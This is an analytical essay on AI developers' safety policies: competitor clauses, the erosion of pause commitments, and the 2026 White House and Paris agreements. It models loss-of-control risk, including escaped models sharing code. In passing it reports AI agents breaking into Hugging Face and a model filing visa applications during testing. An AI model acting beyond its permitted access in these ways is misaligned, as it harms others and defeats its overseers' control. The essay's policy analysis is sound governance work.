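A safeguard that rivals lack may protect nobody. If two models can explain how to make a known pathogen and only one refuses, a terrorist will presumably use the other. The refusals would then inconvenience biologists without stopping an attack. Safeguards can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models during training and testing took roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. A developer might do more good by using those resources on a problem that its rivals' carelessness does not affect.

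This reasoning is most persuasive for protecting model weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anybody can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice seems to permit this comparison for security against theft, provided the other model is open. They found it less clear whether the code also allows a company to weaken safety measures, such as refusals, because of a competitor.

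Other industries offer some precedent. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This principle prevents new systems from lowering safety, whereas a competitor clause lets a company lower its own. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk, though those laboratories work under strict regulation.

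A clause with conditions also has an advantage over no clause. Any company that finds its safeguards too expensive can rewrite its policy and choose its own explanation. OpenAI's clause does not prevent this, but it specifies in advance what the company must prove and disclose, which gives outsiders a standard to hold it to if it blames a competitor.

### What a developer must know about its rival

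Before using such a clause, a developer must establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Developers find this hard even with their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on system cards, research papers and press releases, which may be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. A developer that overestimates the rival's model could lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

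The developer must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Outsiders can send a model forbidden requests and count the refusals, but they can't see all of the safeguards behind its answers. For instance, a company may not disclose how it detects suspicious accounts, to avoid helping people evade detection. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection in different ways, one by training its model to refuse and the other by filtering its model's answers. An observer who looked only for filters would wrongly conclude that the first company had no protection.

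Comparing safeguards also requires a common measure of their strength. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company's standard for High capability was "super vague" and left unclear how much assurance would be enough. Without a clearer standard, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it was more protective than a competitor. According to its announcement about Astra, OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Such ratings would make refusals and filters easier to compare, but not security against theft or the monitoring of internal models.

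Cooperation could also help developers judge each other's safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. But a company that wants to save money has a motive to find its rival's safeguards inadequate, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can reinforce such biases. None of the frameworks they examined explained how the company would make these judgements.

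### When a second unsafe model adds risk

Even a developer that has judged its rival correctly must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. How much the risk would rise depends on the kind of harm.

If a developer lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's unsafe model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A criminal may use the best-known chatbot, unaware that a more obscure model would give better answers. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 60 would find the rival's model while the other 40 would try only the famous one. If the famous model's developer drops its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 60 to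 100. Two models can also have complementary strengths, so a criminal could use both to get help with an attack that neither could support alone.

The number of accidents depends mainly on how many people use a model. Suppose models without a certain safeguard give seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000. A careless rival with 10 million users would harm 100 people. If a developer with 50 million users dropped the same safeguard, it would harm another 500, regardless of what the rival did.

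The argument is weakest for loss of control, in which a model acts on its own and people cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues imagine a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event and point out that a second one could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one model causes an event is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

With ten such models, the combined risk would be about 9.6%. It would be lower if the same circumstances tended to set off every model, because the events would then often coincide. It would be higher if escaped models helped each other, for example by exchanging code.

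OpenAI's framework does not quantify a "meaningful" increase in risk, so a company could still argue that one extra percentage point doesn't qualify. But the framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions. Raising the chance of $200 billion in damage by one percentage point adds an expected loss of $2 billion, which most people would consider meaningful.

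The claim that the harm would have happened anyway might also fail in court. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to make him fatally ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without its mine, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A developer that had removed a safeguard could also hardly claim that it had not foreseen the danger. Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis, so this is a reason for caution rather than a prediction of how courts would rule.

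### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways that competitor clauses could spread one company's carelessness. One is a "race to the bottom", in which a single defector leads many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time. In the six-developer example, B broke its promise after one rival had done so, but E kept its promise until four had. A clause that refers to "another" developer sets the threshold at one for every company that adopts it, so the least careful company determines the standard for all of them without a chain of further defections.

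A rival that never made a safety commitment can trigger Anthropic's 2024 clause or OpenAI's, just as a defector can. Strict compliance by every signatory would therefore not prevent this kind of erosion.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should limit the damage. If every developer made that promise and judged the others correctly, safeguards would fall to slightly above the careless company's level and stop there. But the promise fails if developers underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 100 points, and each underestimates the other's by 10% and lowers its own to 5% above that estimate. The first company thinks its rival has 90 points and goes down to 94.5. The second then thinks the first has about 85 and goes down to 89.3. After ten such moves, safeguards are at 57 points, even though each company believed at every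 step that it was the more careful of the two.

The slower path, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic, can happen without anyone making a mistake. Companies weaken their safeguards in small steps, and the slight increases in total risk accumulate. In a hypothetical industry of six companies, the yearly risk of disaster starts at 1%, and each company relaxes a safeguard twice a year. Each change raises the total risk by 5% of its current level, which the company regards as too little to matter. The first change adds only 0.05 percentage points. After a year and twelve changes, the risk is 1.8% (1% × 1.05¹²), and after two years it is 3.2%.

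The risk more than triples because each company compares its change with the level left by the previous changes. If all six had to keep the total within 5% of the original level, the second change would break the limit. But someone would have to track the total and decide which company could use the allowance.

Williams and colleagues describe what the clauses make possible but report no case of either kind of erosion. Developers also have reasons not to use a clause even when they could. A company trusted for its caution may find it easier to win customers and hire good researchers, and it could lose some of that trust by publicly lowering its safeguards.

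### Anthropic's reversed design

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the 2024 clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival's were weak. Anthropic blamed the change on a collective action problem among developers. The policy now contains a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Under the appendix, Anthropic takes on extra duties if it has a clear lead or if its rivals have strong safeguards.

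The appendix describes three situations. Anthropic does not list specific evidence that would show each had arisen, so the evidence in the last column below is inferred.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead | Reliable information about competitors' unreleased models |
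| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can | Detailed safety arguments from all of them, preferably checked by outsiders |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | Test results and costs for that safeguard |

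A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The promises to delay therefore apply only to very advanced models, and Anthropic decides when a model qualifies.

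The reversal also changes what Anthropic must do when it knows little about its rivals. The 2024 clause required it to keep its safeguards unless it had evidence that a competitor lacked them, while the appendix requires it to delay only if it has good evidence of a lead or of strong safeguards elsewhere. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

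A single careless competitor can still release Anthropic from its promise to match rivals' safeguards, which applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong ones. If each of five competitors had an independent 90% chance of proving that its safeguards were strong, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. If one failed and was also close behind Anthropic, neither promise to delay would apply. The old clause might have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in that situation, whereas the new policy leaves in place the plan that does not depend on rivals, which includes keeping the ASL-3 protections or better ones. In April 2026, Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it.

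The promise to match safe competitors is a written commitment to cooperate if others do, which suits an assurance game. But if every developer made only this promise, each could wait for the others to show that they were safe. Anthropic tries to avoid this by providing evidence first. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and hopes competitors will demonstrate their own safeguards as clearly.

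The commitment about better safeguards is the easiest to trigger, because a competitor only has to publish one convincing result. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests does not quite trigger it, because Anthropic would have to run its own models on the same tests to know whether it was behind. This commitment is also the weakest, because it requires effort but no delay.

Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies partly on that argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the officer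 responsible for the policy. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but unlike OpenAI's clause, they do not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its competitors.

### Whether any developer has used a clause

There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has lowered a safeguard under a competitor clause. OpenAI had an obvious reason to use its clause for Astra, because the model's release had to wait for new safeguards. But OpenAI justified the release by the strength of those safeguards, and its safety overview for the launch does not mention a rival's weaker protections. This silence is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not use the clause, which would have required it to announce any adjustment. However, OpenAI may have had no opportunity to use it, if no competitor had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

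During the 16 months that Anthropic had its broader clause, it strengthened safeguards by introducing early protections for Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals press ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Outsiders can infer much less from silence by Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies compare a model with what competitors already offer when they assess how dangerous it is, before they would consider lowering a safeguard. If one of them concluded that its model added little, the model might never reach the level that calls for stronger safeguards. Outsiders would see that the model was below the threshold but might not learn that a rival's release was the reason.

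OpenAI's clause may soon change. The company had expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra about two weeks later. If the new version keeps the clause but no longer requires OpenAI to announce adjustments, competitors and the public could no longer infer from the company's silence that it had made none.

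## Whether rivals' conduct caused the retreat from pause commitments

A developer that pauses work gives its rivals time to catch up, so if rivals' conduct erodes safety promises, pause commitments should be among the first that companies abandon. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The dates of these changes and the companies' stated reasons make it possible to compare the theory that defection spreads with other explanations.

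### What Anthropic changed

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model was about to reach a new threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. The next major version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), no longer contains this general duty.

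| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general duty to pause |
| Help for amateurs with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Protecting model weights against state hackers | Required at later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | The case is a recommendation, at a higher threshold |
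| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It still promises filters at least as robust as its original ones, along with access controls, rewards for people who find flaws, and security measures. But it weakened its promises about safeguards for more dangerous models.

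The new risk reports cover public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. In them, Anthropic must explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, so it could publish a report admitting that the risk is high and carry on. A report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

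The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards and other safety work, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By 2 April, Anthropic had achieved two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, so this early progress is weak evidence of whether the company will feel as much pressure from the roadmap as it did from the threat of a pause.

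Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April, it strengthened oversight by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires that at least 200 employees receive fully unredacted reports, down from all staff with regular clearance. In the same version, Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it, but this is an intention that a rival could not accuse it of breaking.

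### Fear of a race that had not happened

Anthropic cited its rivals' pace as one reason for the rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The chief executive and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

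But Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The company had not paused and then lost ground to a competitor. Fear of future defection thus contributed to the retreat, whereas the theory attributes such retreats to defection that has already happened. Still, the statement is not evidence that rivals had behaved well, because a developer that has never had to pause cannot have lost ground by pausing, however careless its competitors are.

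Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the new policy. The first was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It is hard to persuade a competitor or a government to act on ambiguous evidence.

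Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and politicians had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in safety. Finally, a single company could not provide some of the security that more dangerous models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

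Anthropic did not regard the old policy as a failure. It had introduced the ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Companies can evidently copy each other's commitments as well as their breaches, although the later frameworks may also have been partly a response to government requests.

### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

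Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly because of the incentives the old policy created inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet the safeguards required at that point only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much. Staff who assessed the models were therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that the thresholds were still some way off. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

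He also argued that impossible goals are poor motivators. A runner trying to beat a personal record over five kilometres will run faster than one trying to set a world record. Many departments had worked together to make models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons, a goal that was ambitious but achievable. The next level did not feel achievable, and staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

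Karnofsky rejected the suggestion that Anthropic was signalling it would defect first in a prisoner's dilemma. Some companies close behind the leaders, he wrote, would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Those companies resemble developer A in the six-developer example, which breaks its promise whatever the others do. His account differs somewhat from the official one in Anthropic's policy, which cites a collective action problem. Karnofsky does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and says the revision was meant above all to correct design flaws. He acknowledges that people at the company give different accounts of what changed, and believes they are being honest.

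He also predicted that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's two-week pause six months later makes that prediction look too pessimistic, though a pause that short may not count as significant, and OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in.

Many readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* saw a broken promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. One commenter pointed out that Karnofsky, through his wife, and Anthropic's chief executive both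 have a large financial interest in the company. That is a reason to want evidence beyond Karnofsky's own account, though it does not refute his arguments.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Habryka in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

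GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind, though they had always doubted it would do so. It could keep the commitment and invoke its competitor clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and offer something in return.

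Williams and Freund still expected the change to make the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. Releasing such a model in defiance of a pause commitment would have caused an outcry, but disclosing the danger in a risk report will not. They also listed modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. These would hardly have slowed the company down, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

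### Four companies in order

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the four companies' retreat "moving goalposts". The institute's summary does not date the changes, and its advice to the companies suggests that the four cases are not equally clear. It asks Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but makes no such request of OpenAI or Meta. The companies' own frameworks, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra, give this sequence:

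| Date | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows itself to lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Says that adopting its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | Publishes its first framework, which counts a model as critical only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
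| March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models get there |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds a competitor clause but keeps its duty to halt development at the Critical level |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removes its February clause but keeps a narrower one about protecting weights |
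| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gives up its pause commitment |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses part of its training because Astra may be Critical |

Only Anthropic clearly dropped a pause commitment. In December 2025, METR still listed all four companies among the six whose frameworks set conditions for halting both development and deployment. OpenAI had weakened its commitment by adding exceptions, but its duty to halt development still applied when Astra appeared. Meta's commitment depended on other companies' models from the start, so it is unclear what the reviewers think Meta later weakened. Google DeepMind's published changes in 2025 tightened its framework in some ways and loosened it in others. Between December 2025 and 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI may have loosened their conditions for pausing.

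The sequence also leaves out Microsoft and G42, the companies that would make the best comparison. They were the other two on METR's list, but the institute did not grade them. If they kept their commitments under the same competitive pressure, that pressure would look like a weaker explanation for the retreat.

### What each explanation predicts

At least five explanations could account for the retreat, and they lead to different expectations:

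| Explanation | When companies weaken the promise | Reasons they give | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a visible defector | Soon after a rival's breach | The breach, or what the rival gained by it | The least committed developer |
| Expected defection | Before the promise becomes expensive, with or without a breach | What rivals would do during a pause | The developer with the strictest promise |
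| A shared change in politics or markets | At about the same time, after the change | Regulation, investors or customers | No particular developer |
| A promise that proved unworkable | As models approach the threshold | Unclear tests, or safeguards nobody can build | The developer closest to a demanding threshold |
| A promise that was never firm | When it first threatens to cost something | The right to revise it | The first developer to face a real cost |

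The last two explanations predict similar timing, so dates alone cannot distinguish them. Companies' stated reasons help only a little, because a company that never meant to keep its promise would also have reason to call it unworkable.

### Imitation and expected defection

The weakest explanation for Anthropic's decision is that it imitated a visible defector. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, before most of that year's late and missing safety reports. Several signatories did miss the Seoul deadline that month. But all of these breaches concerned documents, and none showed a company profiting by ignoring a duty to pause. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky named any breach as a reason.

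The order in which developers retreated also doesn't fit a chain of defections. In the six-developer example, the developer that cares least about its reputation moves first and the most committed one holds out. Anthropic ranked first or second in all three assessments of developers' safety practices, but it abandoned its pause commitment more openly than any of the others. Still, Karnofsky needed a year to get the new policy adopted, and the breaches of 2025 may have helped him persuade colleagues, though only internal records could show whether they did.

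Competitor clauses spread in a way that looks more like imitation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced theirs within about six months of Anthropic's broader version, and GovAI notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI did copy the idea, they copied a company that had formally revised its policy rather than broken it. They may also have got the idea from METR, which suggested in 2023 that developers write such flexibility into their policies. Companies could have followed that advice without copying each other.

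Expected defection fits Anthropic's case much better. The company had made an unusually strict promise, changed its policy before it had to pause, and gave its rivals' likely behaviour as a reason. Its new policy also makes its promises to delay depend on what competitors do, which would be pointless if rivals' conduct made no difference. Karnofsky allowed that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, though he did not think such assurance plausible.

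This explanation is incomplete because nobody has said what led Anthropic to expect defection. Broken promises by fellow signatories might have, but Karnofsky was concerned about companies that would welcome a rival's pause, and he did not name them or say whether they had promised anything. If they had not signed, Anthropic would have had the same fear even if every signatory had kept its word. A company that wants to avoid an expensive duty also has a motive to blame its competitors.

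### Politics, unworkable promises and weak ones

The politics of AI had changed since developers wrote the first frameworks. In late 2023, leading scientists had recently begun to warn the public about catastrophic risks, Britain was about to host its AI safety summit, and the White House was preparing an executive order on AI. Karnofsky recalls that hopes for strict regulation were then close to their peak. Early supporters of the frameworks had counted on regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in favour of these policies, argued that the policies would make a pause more likely but could not replace regulation.

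Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each loosened some of their safety commitments between February and April 2025, soon after a new US administration took office. A shared political cause could explain the timing, but so could the Seoul deadline, which gave companies a reason to publish or update frameworks that February. Politics is a weaker explanation for what Anthropic did a year later. Karnofsky wrote that the weak prospects for regulation were already well known by then. California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require safety frameworks, so the legal pressure on developers had in some ways increased.

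The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, which was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The dates match, but little else supports the link. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic refused to give way, and Karnofsky had started work on the new policy long before.

The timing suggests that the promise had become unworkable, more than that rivals' conduct caused the retreat. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company had relaxed other requirements around the time they became inconvenient. In 2024, it completed a round of tests three days late, and its next policy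 extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic gave technical reasons each time, saying, for instance, that the shorter interval led to rushed tests and that theft by insiders added little to the risks in question.

Critics noticed the pattern early. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared in May 2025, nine months before the company dropped its pause commitment. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that the company could not protect its models against state hackers and would change the requirement before having to meet it. If that recollection is accurate, an outsider predicted the revision without relying on any theory about defectors.

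The promise to pause was "unworkable" only in the sense that Anthropic could not build defences against the best state hackers while keeping up with OpenAI and Google. It could still have paused, and if every competitor had stopped too, keeping the promise would have been painful but workable. The two best explanations for Anthropic's decision are therefore hard to separate, because the safeguards were too difficult to finish in time and waiting for them would have left Anthropic too far behind its rivals. Rivals could have had this effect just by continuing to work, even if they broke no promises.

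The final possibility is that Anthropic's promise was never firm. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, which included a clause for emergencies from the beginning. Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader then asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty beforehand.

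However, Karnofsky describes effects that an empty promise would not have had. The promise put pressure on the people who assessed the models, and Anthropic took at least a year to remove it. The company also applied the ASL-3 protections before it was sure that its policy required them. Anthropic seems to have been willing to build expensive filters to keep the promise, but not to accept a pause that could last years.

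### What happened after Anthropic moved

Version 3.0 was a formal revision by a leading developer that every competitor could see, so it is a clearer test of whether retreat spreads than a missing model card. If visible retreat does spread, other developers should have weakened their own pause commitments after February 2026, and the evidence would be stronger if they cited Anthropic. Karnofsky hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, while GovAI feared that they would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports and roadmap.

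The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence 99 days after Anthropic's revision, and its summary does not separate what companies did before the revision from what they did after it. The known exceptions in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks date from 2025, so Anthropic's revision cannot have caused them. OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it did not follow Anthropic's example. It paused training in August, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although its framework did not require this. OpenAI was also rewriting that framework in August. If the new version weakens the duty to halt development, that would be the best evidence so far that Anthropic's example had spread.

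Companies expanded other safeguards while scaling back their pause commitments. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, and Meta added provisions on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Fear of falling behind could produce this mixture, because adding a chapter to a framework takes a company little time, while a pause takes a great deal. Legal requirements could also produce it, if they call for documents more often than pauses. A general loss of interest in safety would not, since companies were adding safeguards in other areas.

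### What four companies can establish

Four companies are too few to test five explanations statistically. If they moved in random order, a prediction of which moved first would be right one time in four, and even a prediction of the whole order would be right one time in 24, or about 4%. The companies are also not independent, since they hire each other's staff, read each other's frameworks and answer to the same governments.

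Anthropic's case is by far the best documented, with nine dated versions of its policy and a long explanation from the person who led the rewrite. The public knows much less about why the other three companies changed their frameworks, so generalizing from Anthropic's case can mislead. Imitation might have mattered more at one of them.

The evidence can still shift the odds. If someone first thought imitation and expected defection were equally likely to explain Anthropic's decision, and judged the known facts four times as probable under expected defection, they should now give expected defection a probability of 80% and imitation 20%. The facts do little to separate expected defection from an unworkable promise, because most of them are about equally probable under both. A better test would be whether Anthropic was willing to restore its pause commitment after its main rivals had all adopted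 credible ones. Willingness would suggest that fear of defection had been the main obstacle, while refusal would suggest that the thresholds themselves were the problem.

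## How the 2026 agreements and laws treat developers that defect

A developer that is willing to hold back if its rivals do needs to know which of them have made the same promise, who checks compliance, how much of the findings becomes public, what the consequences of a breach would be, and whether anyone's duties depend on others taking part. The agreements that developers signed in late 2026 leave most of these points open, but the laws that now apply to developers settle several of them.

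### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four "layers" that each company should set up:

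1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

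The third layer adds an auditor, which the White House commitments of 2023 lacked. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord does not require anyone to publish the findings, so a rival might never learn that an auditor had found a serious failure. The second layer repeats a promise companies made in 2023 to "empower" internal teams. Only two of the sixteen signatories could document that they had done so.

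If one of the six signatory companies ignores the accord, the other five still owe everything they promised, but they get no protection against that company. Duball reported that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a signatory, wrote the first draft of the Trump AI accord. He sent a draft round before the White House lunch where the executives agreed on it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Competitors who write their own agreement in a week will probably include little that any of them would find hard to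 accept.

### Deadlines without penalties

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that follows up on the accord, gave it some substance. In its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told companies to report any such rogue behaviour and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not name a penalty, and they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

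*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the task force agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

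News reports disagree about how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. In practice, a binding deadline with no consequence is hard to distinguish from a voluntary one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes only that the companies "will aim" to meet the dates.

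The first deadline had not arrived when the White House published the list, so no company has yet met or broken one. That deadline will still be a useful test, because only half of the Seoul signatories published a finished safety framework on time, and rivals will notice if a company announces no auditor by January. They will find it harder to judge a company that hires a friendly auditor and gives it little to examine.

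The accord has no written penalty, but a developer that breaks it could still face consequences. The US government is a large customer, and its treatment of Anthropic over military uses of Claude showed that it will pressure a developer that displeases it. A company might keep its word to Trump for that reason alone. But in Anthropic's case, the government pressured a company that wanted stricter limits. Developers cannot count on the government to penalize careless rivals, because any penalty would depend on what the administration wants at the time.

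### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House lunch, President Macron of France hosted the signing of a second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign.

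Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. The shutdown promise is one of the more relevant in the agreement because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept this promise, because a shutdown mechanism isn't publicly visible until someone needs to use it.

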